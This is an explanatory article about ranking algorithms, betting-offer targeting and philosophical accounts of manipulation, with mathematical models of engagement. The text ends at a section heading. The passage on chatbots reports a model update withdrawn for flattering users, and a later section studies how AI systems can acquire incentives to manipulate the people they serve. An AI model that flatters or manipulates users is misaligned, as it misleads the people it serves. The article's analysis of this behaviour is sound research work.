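# Algorithmic nudging toward addiction, gambling and political polarisation, and the line between manipulation and benign persuasion

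## How ranking systems choose what people see, and the terms used to judge them

Algorithmic nudging means using software to steer what people do by choosing and arranging what they see. The software is usually a recommender system, a program that selects and orders the posts, videos, bets or products on each user's screen. Social media companies use recommender systems to build feeds, and betting companies use them to decide which odds and offers a customer sees when they open the app. Chatbots write their answers instead of selecting existing content, but developers also adjust chatbots according to how people respond.

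Most of these systems rely on engagement, meaning measured activity such as clicks, likes, replies, watch time, bets and return visits. Engagement optimisation means choosing what to show to raise predicted engagement. Critics say it keeps people online longer than they want to be, draws gamblers into losses they cannot afford and turns political opponents into enemies. Defenders answer that people engage with what they like, and that an unranked feed would be full of posts they do not care about.

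### How a feed ranks posts

When someone opens the For You feed on X (formerly Twitter), the software first gathers candidate posts. It gathered about 1,700 in the 2025 version of the code, which *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traced from the finished feed back to its inputs. Some candidates come from accounts the user follows, and the rest are strangers' posts that match a model of the user's interests. Filters remove posts that are too old, already seen or flagged as unsafe. For each remaining post, a machine-learning model estimates the chance that the user will like it, reply to it, repost it and so on. The software combines those estimates into a single score, sorts the posts by score and mixes in advertisements. X then logs what the user does and uses the logs to train the next version of the model.

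The estimates draw on other people's behaviour as well as the user's own. The system predicts how one person will react to a post from how similar people reacted to similar posts, a method that *Recommended Selves* (2026), an essay on authenticity and algorithmic filtering, compares to an insurer's.

To get one score out of many estimates, the software multiplies each predicted probability by a weight and adds up the results:

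score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

In this invented example, a like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 15. Post A is a photograph of a friend's dog, and the model gives it a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply. Its score is (0.10 × 1) + (0.01 × 15) = 0.25. Post B is a jab at a political party, with a 4% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a reply, so it scores (0.04 × 1) + (0.05 × 15) = 0.79. The post that starts arguments ranks higher, although the user is less than half as likely to like it. This can happen even if nobody at the company prefers arguments. With these probabilities, B ranks higher whenever a reply weighs more than 1.5 times as much as a like.

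Li and Gao (2026) point out in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* that the probabilities in the formula are forecasts, while the weights are the platform's judgment of how much each reaction is worth. The weights are a policy that the company can change quickly, and they can't be accurate or inaccurate in the way a forecast can.

Instagram works the same way. *Baseline and Incremental* (2026), a paper on work done at its owner, Meta, describes the Instagram feed's score as a weighted sum of engagement predictions. It also reports that the predicted chance of a like has a rank correlation of 0.69 with how often the viewer has liked things in the past (1 would be a perfect match). Much of the prediction therefore reflects the viewer's habits rather than the post itself.

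### The weights X has published

Few platforms disclose their weights. X is the main exception. It released part of its code in 2023 and, Bell (2026), in *X is testing a tool that will let users see if their*, reported, a good deal more on August 13, 2026. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian-language report, lists the main weights in the August release:

| Predicted action | Weight |
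|---|---|
| Copying the post's link to share it | 20 |
| Replying, quoting, or sending by direct message | 5 each |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Tapping "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

Under these weights the dog photograph scores 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10 and the political jab scores 0.02 + 0.25 = 0.27, so the jab still ranks higher. But the invented example left out negative signals. If the model also predicts a 0.4% chance that this user will tap "not interested" on the jab, the jab's score drops by about 0.17 and it falls just below the photograph.

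Many people misread the large negative weights when the code came out. The claim spread that one report cancels 468 likes, because the report weight of 234 divided by the like weight of 0.5 is 468. Antipov relates that X's engineers added a correction the next day. The report weight multiplies the chance that a given viewer will report the post, not the number of people who have already reported it. That chance is on average more than a thousand times smaller than the chance of a like, so it would barely affect the ranking without a very large weight.

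Whether a high weight on replies favours quarrels is also less clear than the example suggests, because the formula treats an insult and a considered answer alike. Li and Gao class replies as the more thoughtful kind of engagement because replying takes reading and writing, while a like takes one tap. They compared posts about the 2024 US election with the same total engagement. On posts linking to low-credibility sources, replies made up 33.0% of all replies, reposts and quotes, compared with 46.4% on posts linking to high-credibility sources. On this evidence, a large reply weight could help better-sourced posts, though the comparison does not separate civil replies from angry ones.

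The weights also change. In 2023 a reply had a weight of 13.5, 27 times that of a like, and by August 2026 it had only ten times the weight of a like. But when Li and Gao put the new weights into their simulation of the feed, the order of posts barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.995 with the old order). The August figures are already out of date. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's running commentary on the code, Mick puts a like at 0.708 and "not interested" at −55.72 by December 2026. He also describes new labels for posts designed to attract replies. Such posts would lose their reply points, but he could not confirm that X had switched on that last step.

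According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unsigned walk-through of the August code, the ranking model makes about sixty predictions per post, and several adjustments follow the weighted sum. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, and a post from an account the user does not follow keeps 75%. When two people follow each other, the reply weight on their original posts rises from 5 to 20.

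In X's 2025 code release, Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where the running system depended on a model, service, list or setting that X had left out. The components that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. The August 2026 release filled part of that gap. In an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, Keith Coleman, a vice president of product at X, said that outsiders could now run the ranker themselves. They still cannot confirm that X runs the code it publishes.

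### Betting offers and chatbot answers

A betting app can use the same loop, with bonuses, odds and homepage tiles as the candidates and deposits, bets and return visits as the predicted actions. The best public overview is *AI and interactive gambling* (2026), a report by the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), which has powers over online gambling in Australia. Sportsbet, which holds close to half of Australia's online betting market, feeds real-time customer data into recommendation engines that decide what appears on the homepage and which odds to display. Betby, a supplier of betting software, says its tools rank content by a customer's past and current activity and the behaviour of similar customers.

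The report does not include any betting company's formula, and ACMA notes that some firms are reluctant to say how they use AI. As a hypothetical example of how such a formula could work, suppose a bonus costs the firm $5 and raises the chance that a customer returns today by 30 percentage points. One customer typically loses $60 per visit and another loses $10. Sending the bonus earns the firm an expected 0.3 × $60 − $5 = $13 from the first customer and 0.3 × $10 − $5 = −$2 from the second. A firm maximising expected earnings would send the bonus only to the customer who loses more. The calculation does not account for whether that customer can afford the loss.

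Firms can also use the same records to reduce harm. Rising stakes and longer sessions are warning signs, and ACMA describes systems that respond to them with suggested breaks, betting limits or temporary restrictions. Both uses rely on much the same prediction technology, but firms act on the predictions differently.

With a chatbot, the loop runs mostly during training. Developers collect people's ratings of answers, often by asking which of two answers is better. They train a second model to predict those ratings, then adjust the chatbot to produce answers with high predicted ratings. People tend to rate agreement and praise highly, so this method can make the chatbot flatter users. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering. The company said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had likely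 contributed.

Training on ratings differs from ranking a feed, though, because a high rating means that someone approved of an answer, not that they stayed longer or came back. Such training becomes engagement optimisation in the full sense only if the developer also rewards long conversations or return visits.

### Terms for influence and for harm

A nudge is a change in how options are presented that steers choice without removing options or changing incentives much. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the word in 2008. A standard example is a cafeteria that puts fruit at eye level. The order of a feed fits the definition, since users can scroll past the top post. Chan, Choi and colleagues measured the strength of this nudge in *The Ranking Effect* (2025). They showed 585 people screenshots of Reddit's popular feed, rotating the same ten posts through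 different positions, and asked which posts they would like to read more about. Moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place cut its odds of selection by about 40%. Participants seldom gave position as a reason for their choice, and their ratings of the posts' relevance, trustworthiness and quality did not change with position.

A nudge in the strict sense leaves incentives unchanged, so a betting bonus is not one. Choosing when to offer the bonus, and to whom, is closer to a nudge. Australia's competition regulator calls systems of personalised nudges that are continually adjusted using data "hyper-nudging", and warns that firms could use them to manipulate consumers.

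A dark pattern is an interface design that pushes people into choices they would not otherwise make. For example, an app might take a deposit in one tap but hide withdrawal behind six screens. The definition overlaps with that of a nudge, since any nudge that works changes some choices. A design is usually called a dark pattern rather than a nudge when it relies on concealment, obstruction or pressure. Manipulation is a broader moral term for influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion (offering reasons and evidence that a person can weigh) and that people usually think is wrong. Philosophers disagree about its exact definition.

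Among the terms for harm, "addiction" needs the most care. Compulsive use is use that continues although the person wants to use less, but a clinical diagnosis requires more. Under the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's manual, a diagnosis of gambling disorder requires at least four of nine listed signs within a year, together with significant distress or impairment. The manual has no diagnosis of social media addiction, so a survey that reports "addicted" users of an app has usually measured something weaker.

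Engagement data alone cannot identify compulsive use, because an hour of scrolling looks the same in the log whether or not the user regrets it. Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which are inferred from what people do, from stated preferences, which are what people say they want. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025), a report by an expert group on recommender systems, argues that platforms need data beyond engagement, such as surveys, to learn what users value over the long term.

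Problem gambling is gambling that harms the gambler or others. Researchers often measure it with the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI), nine questions about the past twelve months, such as whether the person has bet more than they could really afford to lose or gone back to try to recover their losses. Each answer scores from 0 to 3, for a maximum of 27. A total of 8 or more counts as problem gambling, and 3 to 7 as moderate risk. The PGSI is a screening tool and does not replace a diagnosis.

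Affective polarisation is dislike of the opposing political side relative to one's own. It is different from disagreement about policy. As Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, policy disagreement is a basic feature of democracy and need not do harm. Affective polarisation is usually measured with a feeling thermometer, on which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who gives their own party 80 and the other party 25 has a gap of 55 degrees. In the United States the average gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over the past few decades. An effect of one or two degrees is therefore small for an individual but equals a few years of the national trend.

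### Two questions: cause and wrong

Arguments about algorithmic nudging often confuse the causal question of whether the system changes people with a moral one. Heavy users of a feed may be angrier than light users because the feed made them angry, or because angry people like feeds. To find out which, a researcher has to specify the comparison (a chronological feed, a feed with different ranking weights, or no feed at all) and the change in question. Claiming a preference shift, in which the system alters what a person wants, goes much further than claiming a shift in clicks, which the Reddit experiment shows is easy to produce.

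Whether an influence is morally wrong is a separate question from whether it changes behaviour. A reminder to take medicine changes behaviour, and few people object to it. Conversely, a firm that sends bonuses to customers it knows are in trouble does wrong even if they ignore the offers.

Answering both questions takes more than one kind of evidence. Philosophical argument can define what would make an influence manipulative, but not establish how often manipulation happens. Mathematical models can show what follows from stated assumptions, for instance that a system built to maximise clicks would gain by changing its users' tastes. Only observation can show whether real systems do this. Published code shows what a company counts and how much weight it gives each action, but not the effect on users.

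Randomised experiments are the best evidence of cause. Stray and colleagues randomly assigned 9,386 people to ordinary feeds or to one of five altered rankings, and the altered feeds narrowed the thermometer gap by about 1.5 degrees. Because assignment was random, prior differences between users are unlikely to explain the change. However, the participants had all agreed to install a browser extension on a desktop computer, and the result doesn't show what would happen if a platform changed everyone's feed at once and users began to write posts to suit the new ranking. Such trials also test whether a less harmful design is workable, which affects how much to blame a company for keeping the old one.

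Betting account data track real money over long periods better than surveys do. Without random assignment, however, they cannot show whether an offer caused a customer's losses or went to someone who was already losing. Court records and internal documents are the main evidence of intent, since they show what staff knew and what they chose to do about it. But they become public through lawsuits or leaks, so they are not a representative sample of a company's conduct. Legal tests determine when a regulator or court can act, and some conduct they permit may still be manipulative.

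## Philosophical arguments about when influence becomes manipulation

Defining manipulation as any influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion is too broad. A job applicant's suit gives the interviewer little evidence of how she works day to day, yet few people would accuse her of manipulation for wearing it. To find what separates manipulation from such harmless influence, philosophers usually propose a definition and test it against cases. A definition fails if it excludes obvious manipulation or includes influence that nobody minds.

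The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Robert Noggle, 2018, revised March 2026) separates what manipulation is from when it is wrong. An interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is may well be doing the right thing, so few philosophers make wrongness part of the definition. Jongepier and Klenk's *Online manipulation* (2022) relays another reason from the philosopher Allen Wood, which is that if "manipulative" already meant "wrong", calling social media manipulative could not explain what is wrong with it. A common view is that manipulation is presumptively wrong. The presumption does not apply in some settings, such as a feint in football, and in others, such as the bomb case, something more important outweighs it.

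### Bypassing reason and hidden influence

The most familiar idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. The usual example is subliminal advertising as people imagine it, in which a message flashes by too fast to notice and makes the viewer buy a cola. If manipulation had to work like that, almost nothing would count, since even flatterers and people who exaggerate give their targets something to think about. If every non-rational influence counted, so would wearing a suit to a job interview or showing people gruesome pictures of what smoking does to the lungs. A defender of this wider definition could answer that fear is a rational response to lung disease. But then the definition has to specify which emotional appeals are rational, which is close to the question it was supposed to settle.

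Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) propose a more definite test in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*. They define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing another person's decision by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides. An influence is covert if the target is unaware of it and could not easily find out. The definition suits online platforms, which can use their records to detect when a particular person is vulnerable and change their interfaces in response. Susser and colleagues cite internal Facebook documents that an Australian newspaper exposed in 2017. According to the newspaper, Facebook could work out from teenagers' activity when they felt stressed, anxious or useless. Facebook said it had never used this information to target advertisements at them.

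The Reddit experiment suggests that the order of a feed is often a covert influence in this sense too, because participants seldom named position as a reason for their choices.

However, much manipulation happens in the open. A teenager who nags for a phone hides nothing, and the victim of a guilt trip usually knows what the other person wants. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) discusses the "Daisy" advertisement from the 1964 US presidential election, which showed a small child counting petals just before a nuclear explosion and insinuated that Barry Goldwater would start a war. Commentators often cite it as a prime example of political manipulation, although its appeal to fear was obvious.

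Susser and colleagues reply that an open guilt trip is usually a failed attempt at a hidden one, and that people who notice an influence can allow for it when they decide. That may be true of flattery, but nagging works because the target notices it. Noticing doesn't always help with apps, either. In their introduction to *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, Jongepier and Klenk admit that one of them has installed screen-time warnings and happily dismisses them to keep scrolling. Concealment is therefore not the whole problem, and telling viewers that a video was chosen to keep them up would not solve it.

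### Trickery and pressure

In 1996 Noggle proposed that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, attention if it dwells on something irrelevant, and an emotion if it does not suit the situation. Iago does all of this to Othello. A betting company would be trying something similar if its app played a fanfare when a customer got back $2 of a $5 stake, since the fanfare would encourage him to feel like a winner when he had lost $3.

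Philosophers who accept this account disagree about whose standards count. In Noggle's 1996 version, the relevant standards are the manipulator's own. By those standards, a tipster who sincerely believes in a worthless betting system would not be manipulating his customers, though he might be if the standards were objective.

Either way, the account has trouble explaining manipulation that works through pressure. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk gives the example of Mark, a terrible cook who tells his wife Carola to eat the lunch he made or he will hurt himself. Carola may believe nothing false, and her alarm may be appropriate.

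Some philosophers therefore treat manipulation as pressure too weak to amount to coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who doubts that he needs a drug but takes it because his doctor will be upset if he refuses. This view accounts for the cases of Mark and the nagging teenager but not for Iago, whose method is deceit. Most of its supporters claim only that pressure is one way to manipulate.

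Defining manipulation as "trickery or pressure" covers both sets of cases without explaining what they have in common. Noggle's latest answer, from 2025, is that both induce mistakes. Trickery produces a faulty state of mind, while pressure gets people to act against their own better judgment, which philosophers call akrasia. This account fits compulsive use well, since a midnight notification can get someone who had decided to sleep back onto the app without deceiving them. It fits Carola's case less well. She may judge it best to eat a bad lunch to stop her husband from hurting himself, but Mark has still manipulated her.

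Other tactics change the target's situation without changing their mind. Noggle's political example is the wrecking amendment, which legislators attach to a bill so that the bill's supporters will vote against it. The app that hides withdrawals behind six screens is similar, because a customer can understand what it is doing and still give up before withdrawing their money.

### Carelessness about reasons

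Klenk thinks that these accounts look in the wrong place. They ask what manipulators intend to do to their targets, and he asks what manipulators fail to care about. On his view a manipulator picks a method of influence without caring whether it reveals reasons to the other person, much as a bullshitter (in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's technical sense) talks without caring whether what he says is true. To avoid manipulating someone, an influencer has to meet two conditions:

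1. The chosen method does reveal to the target reasons for doing what the influencer wants.
2. If it had not revealed such reasons, the influencer would have chosen a different method.

Mark fails because he would use whatever got the lunch eaten. A politician who wins votes with sound arguments for protecting the environment, but does not care about the environment, also fails. Her voters have reasoned well, so she meets the first condition, but she used good arguments only because they happened to work. Many people will hesitate to say that she manipulated anyone, and this is the least convincing of Klenk's cases.

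An influencer can reveal reasons without arguing, since a picture or a show of emotion can also help someone see what matters. The influencer can even be indifferent to other people's goals. Klenk's example is a marketer who puts up a poster listing the real benefits of a medicine without caring about the goals of passers-by. But on a strict reading of the second condition, a marketer who would have switched to a jingle if jingles sold better is manipulating people even with an accurate poster, and outsiders can rarely find out what someone would have done instead.

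Klenk's criterion is easier to check in a ranking formula. None of the main weights that X published in August 2026 measures whether a post helps the reader judge anything, so on Klenk's account engagement optimisation is manipulative by default. So is a music app that ranks songs by how long people will listen, though hardly anyone objects to that. Klenk accepts that much manipulation is harmless, including much of the manipulation between lovers or between parents and small children. He holds that it is wrong only where the setting calls for persuasion. His definition covers cases of open influence that a definition based on hidden influence leaves out, but it leaves most of the task of separating wrongful manipulation from harmless manipulation to a later moral judgment.

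Some philosophers doubt that any definition will work. Shlomo Cohen argued in 2025 that manipulation is a cluster concept, with clear cases at either end and no sharp line between them. Features that make an influence more manipulative include exploitation of psychological weaknesses, lack of transparency and unwanted effects on the target. Anne Barnhill suggests that when people call an influence manipulative, we find out which feature bothers them and ask whether that feature is a problem. Experimenters still need a definition they can use for scoring, and Google DeepMind has a working one for its studies of chatbots.

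### Whether nudges manipulate

Thaler and Sunstein defended nudges partly by arguing that no choice can be presented neutrally. A cafeteria manager has to put something at eye level. A surgeon describing the risk of an operation has to give either the 90% survival rate or the 10% fatality rate first. In their view, designers will influence people whatever they do, so they might as well influence them for the better.

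The Stanford Encyclopedia entry answers that the fact that people will always face some non-rational influence does not entitle anyone to use it on them deliberately. It gives the example of Jones, who is on his way to a job interview in a subway carriage so crowded that passengers cannot help bumping into one another. He notices a rival for the job standing by the door and bumps him out just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that does not excuse what Jones did.

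The story shows that the argument from inevitability fails on its own. It is a weaker objection to Thaler and Sunstein's full position, which also requires that the nudge benefit the person, because Jones harmed his rival to help himself. A cafeteria manager who knows that the position of food affects what students eat still has to choose some arrangement, and it is hard to see why ignoring that knowledge would show students more respect. The argument from inevitability does very little to justify ranking feeds by predicted engagement, because a platform that has to put posts in some order could sort them by date or by what users say they value.

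Whether a nudge counts as manipulation depends on the account. Susser and colleagues say nutrition labels are not manipulative, because they are open and help people think. They judge the cafeteria layout "plausibly manipulative" because it works outside awareness and exploits a bias, but add that its benefits may justify it. Klenk reaches a similar verdict on different grounds, since the manager chose the layout because it works and not because it shows anyone a reason to eat salad. He thinks the manager would not count as manipulative on the trickery account, as nobody is trying to give the students a faulty belief or desire.

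If a nudge helps people, the objection to it has to rest on something other than harm, usually autonomy, the capacity to make one's own choices. In *Autonomy and online manipulation*, Klenk and Hancock reply to Susser and colleagues that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous. They argue that researchers have to test whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy, rather than treat it as true by definition.

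In *‘Hypernudge’*, Yeung (2016) uses the term for a nudge that is personalised and updated using data. Yeung compares a speed hump with the navigation in Google Maps. Drivers can ignore either, but the hump is fixed and slows ambulances along with everyone else, whereas Google Maps uses live data to work out a new route after a missed turn. Yeung describes three flows of information behind a hypernudge: the system adjusts each person's options as that person's behaviour changes, sends data back to the designer, who can reuse them elsewhere, and adjusts everyone's options in response to population-wide trends.

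A feed works in much the same way, so the cafeteria is a poor analogy for it. Students who suspect the cafeteria's layout can point to it because they all see the same counter, whereas each user sees a different feed and has no easy way to tell what the system would have shown someone less lonely or less angry. Scale also matters, since a speed hump affects a car or two at a time, while Facebook altered the feeds of nearly 700,000 people in a single experiment on whether emotions spread between users. Yeung calls hypernudges "extremely powerful", but she gives only conceptual reasons to expect a strong effect and does not measure one.

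Sunstein himself now argues for a right not to be manipulated, and *Manipulation As Theft* (2022) gives two grounds for it. The first, which is Kantian, is that manipulation insults people's dignity and deprives them of agency. The second is about welfare. People usually know more about their own lives than outsiders do, so choices that outsiders engineer will tend to be worse. The welfare argument is weaker where the outsider knows more; for example, a betting company's records may be a better guide to a customer's losses than the customer's memory.

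Sunstein (2025), in *The Right Not To Be Manipulated*, argues for a broad moral right but a narrow legal one, because a vague law would cover too much. His Guardian article *Why we need a right not to be manipulated* (2025) sets out the core of the legal right. The worst cases, he wrote, are those in which people do not clearly understand that they are committing to certain terms, and would refuse those terms if they had full knowledge. His examples include hidden fees and subscriptions that are easy to start but hard to cancel. He compares the right to the right to privacy, which two American lawyers proposed in 1890 without being sure what it covered. The test is clearest when people pay money on stated terms. Sunstein says that manipulators also take people's attention, but a user who opens a free feed does not agree to spend a particular number of hours on it, so it is harder to identify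 what they would have refused.

### Whether software can manipulate without intending to

Most of these definitions assume that a manipulator has intentions, and it is not obvious that a ranking model has any. Jongepier and Klenk use an example from the philosopher Marcia Baron to show how natural this assumption is. It would be strange to apologise for manipulating someone by saying that you never meant to and had not realised you were doing it. Yet unwitting manipulation seems possible. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, and on some level that is why she gives them, but she has no conscious plan to do this.

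A program that tries out different notifications and keeps whichever ones bring people back might settle on a message that everybody would call manipulative if a person had written it. One could insist that manipulation needs intent, so this is something else, or one could drop the intent requirement. A third option, which fits well with Klenk's account, is to blame the designers for not taking enough care about what the program might find. Cappuccio, Sandis and Wyatt, in a chapter of *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, treat manipulation through engagement maximisation as an emergent phenomenon, closer to collective action than to any one person's plan.

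*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) breaks the problem into incentives, intent, covertness and harm, which researchers might measure separately.

A system has an incentive to change people if doing so would raise its reward in training. Researchers can look for this incentive by drawing a causal diagram and checking whether a path runs from the system's choices, through the user's state of mind, to the reward. A system with this incentive will not necessarily change people, because it may lack the data or capacity to do so.

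Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends an effect if it can be understood as planning or reasoning about how that effect serves its objective. Intent in this sense does not require an inner life. One possible test is to change how users respond and see whether the system adapts to keep its influence over them. If angry posts stopped drawing replies and the system switched to frightening ones, that would be some evidence of intent. There is no agreed way to measure intent or to say how much is enough. Carroll and colleagues state explicitly that attributing intent to a system does not absolve its designers of responsibility.

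Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Asking people whether they are aware is unreliable, since they may misunderstand the system, and the question itself can prompt them to say yes. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They argue that an influence people know about is persuasion if they accept it and coercion if they don't. The nagging teenager is again a counterexample, because the parents know what is happening and resent it but remain free to refuse.

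Measuring harm requires comparing how a person fares with the system's action to how they would have fared without it. For a feed, the answer may depend on which comparison the researcher picks. Change alone is not harm, because news feeds and programs that pick maths exercises to suit each student would be useless if they never changed anyone's beliefs. For that reason, Carroll and colleagues reject the cautious proposal to treat all intentional influence by AI systems as manipulation.

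Separating the four parts lets researchers establish some without the others. They could show that a feed's training creates an incentive to make users angrier without showing that the feed does so, or that users became angrier without showing that the training rewarded it.

### What users would endorse on reflection

Another approach is to consider what the person wants to want. Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, from second-order desires, such as wanting not to want one. His unwilling addict takes the drug while wishing that the craving did not move him, and Frankfurt calls him a "passive bystander" to the forces at work in him. Étienne Brown applies the idea to feeds in *Recommended Selves*. Someone who stops at a video for twelve seconds may have enjoyed it, wished he saw fewer like it, or been distracted, but the system sends more of the same in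 each case. Brown concludes that systems built on behavioural signals frustrate second-order desires by design, regardless of what anyone at the company intends.

This suggests that an influence is suspect if the person would reject it after thinking about it. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, use this test to separate welcome changes in taste from unwelcome ones. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences. For example, one of them dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them. He would benefit from a system that gradually changed his taste, but not from one that strengthened a taste he was ashamed of. People can also have preferences about how their tastes change, and may welcome a change they set out to make but object to the same change when a company engineers it. Carroll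 and colleagues suggest that a platform could ask users how much time they want to spend on it next month and take the answer into account.

But the system may already have shaped the answer. Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could first influence people's meta-preferences and then change their preferences with their full approval, though they do not know how easy this would be. Even an innocent question can create a desire. Brown imagines a lawyer who discovers that she wants to be a painter only when a colleague asks whether she always saw herself in law.

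The difficulty is worse for political hostility than for compulsive use. People who scroll too much often say so, and their complaint is evidence against the feed. Someone who has come to despise the other party because of his feed may be glad of it and think he finally sees what those people are like. He would pass a test of whether he approves of the influence because the influence worked. It would help to ask him before the feed had any effect, or to ask whether he still approves once he knows how the system chose what he saw. Neither fully solves the problem, because few people today can give an answer that no feed has influenced, and a person can learn that a system picked stories likely to anger him and still believe every one of them.

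### Two cases from betting

Suppose a betting company's customer has lost $400 in an evening. The company's software predicts that he is about to log off and that a free bet would keep him playing, so it sends him one worth $20 that expires at midnight. The terms are accurate and clear, but he does not know that his losses triggered the offer.

Suppose a company opens every new account with a deposit limit of $100 a week. The sign-up screen states the limit, and the customer can raise or remove it there in two taps. The company made the limit a default because it knows most people leave defaults alone.

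| Account | Free bet after losses | Default deposit limit |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | Only on the wide version, since he can think the offer over | Arguably, for customers who never give the limit a thought |
| Hidden influence | Yes, because he cannot see why the offer came when it did | No, because the screen states it |
| Trickery | Only if the company wants him to feel that his luck is about to turn | No |
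| Pressure | A little, from the deadline | Hardly any |
| Inducing mistakes | Yes, if he had decided to stop | Not for most customers |
| Carelessness about reasons | Yes | Yes, because the company chose what would stick |

The free bet is open to the charge of manipulation under all of the accounts, mostly because of its timing. If the company sent the same $20 to every customer each Monday morning, there would be no hidden trigger, and the offer would be much less likely to reach someone just as he was trying to stop. Under Klenk's account, it would still be manipulative if the company used free bets simply because they work.

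The accounts differ more sharply on the default limit, and small changes to its design also matter. If the company moved the limit to a settings page that nobody reads, it would become a hidden influence, much like the cafeteria counter. To satisfy Klenk, the company could show new customers what people typically lose in a year and ask them to choose their own limit. This would respect customers' judgment more but might protect fewer of them.

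Much of this disagreement is about what the word "manipulative" means. Someone who calls both practices manipulative can still think that only the free bet is seriously wrong, because the company gains from a loss that the customer would probably regret the next morning. The limit costs the company money, and many customers would be glad of it. But a rich man who bets for fun may resent the limit and enjoy the free bet. Whether a practice meets the standard of reflective endorsement therefore depends on the individual, and only surveys can show how many customers there are of each kind.

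Barnhill's advice to look at particular features therefore seems the best way to handle real systems. The arguments above suggest six questions:

1. Who gains if the person does what the system encourages, and does the gain depend on the person ending up worse off?
2. Could the person easily find out why the system is showing this to them now?
3. Does the influence rely on a false belief, a feeling that does not fit the facts, or a lapse from something the person had already decided?
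4. Does the system single out people, or moments, of known weakness?
5. Would the designers have dropped the method if it gave people no good reason to act, or were they only checking whether it worked?
6. Would the person have agreed to the influence beforehand, with its workings explained, and how hard is it to refuse or undo now?

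## Mathematical models of engagement, addiction and shifting preferences

Someone who regrets an hour of scrolling has wanted two incompatible things. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models this conflict mathematically. It compares the user to a party guest who absent-mindedly empties a bowl of potato chips. A host who takes the empty bowl as a sign of enjoyment will refill it, though the guest may want it taken away. Like the host, the company in the model cares only about making its users happy but can observe only what they do.

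### Two selves in one session

The model divides the user into a reflective self, who has a view about how long to stay, and an impulsive self, who reacts to whatever is on the screen. Four numbers describe a session:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could have done in the time one item takes.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
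- p is the chance that an item grabs the impulsive self, so that the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

While the reflective self is interested, the user sees one item for certain, a second with chance q, a third with chance q² and so on. That adds up to 1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q) items on average, each with a net value of v − W. Once the reflective self has had enough, further items bring no benefit and still cost W each. The user watches them only for as long as each item grabs the impulsive self, which adds p + p² + … = p/(1 − p) items. Therefore:

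session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose v = 1.5, W = 1, q = 0.9 and p = 0.5. The user wants 10 items and gains 0.5 from each, then watches one more at a cost of 1. The session averages 11 items and is worth +4. The company now tests some changes to the feed:

| Feed | p | q | Items wanted | Unwanted items | Session length | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
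| Original | 0.5 | 0.9 | 10 | 1 | 11 | +4 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.9 | 10 | 4 | 14 | +1 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.5 | 12/13 | 13 | 1 | 14 | +5.5 |
| As moreish as the user will accept | 5/6 | 0.9 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 |

The two feeds with 14 items would score equally well on a test of session length, although one removes three-quarters of the user's benefit and the other adds to it. Even a well-intentioned company lacks the information to tell them apart.

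If the company keeps raising p, sessions get longer until p reaches 5/6, where the visit is worth nothing to the user. Past that point, a user who can foresee how the visit will go stops opening the app, and engagement falls from 15 items to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues offer this as an explanation of why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

The explanation depends on users knowing roughly what a visit will be worth to them. At p = 0.9 a session would last 19 items and be worth −4, so a user with accurate expectations would stay away. Someone who underestimated the pull would keep coming back and watch 19 items each time. The company would record the same session length if it left p at 0.5 and raised q to 17/18, but the session would then be worth +8 to the user.

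Moreishness is not always bad, since a video that is hard to turn off may also be more fun. Suppose that the value of each item rises with p, so that v = 1.5 + 0.4p. The user is then best off at p = 0.5, where a session lasts 11 items and is worth +6. Engagement peaks at about p = 0.9, where a session lasts nearly 19 items and is worth nothing. A company that raised p from zero to that peak would help its users at first and then harm them, while sessions grew longer throughout.

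Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the feed with the longest sessions is not the best feed for the user, it either is more moreish or holds the user's interest for longer with items that are worth less. Padding is an example of the second. If a repair tutorial takes two videos worth 3 each, the viewer nets 4. If the maker stretches it to five videos worth 1.5 each, the viewer nets 2.5 and stays more than twice as long, even though no impulse is involved. They also prove that if no item is very moreish and all items have about the same value, the most engaging feed is close to the best one for the user.

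### How a company or a user could tell the difference

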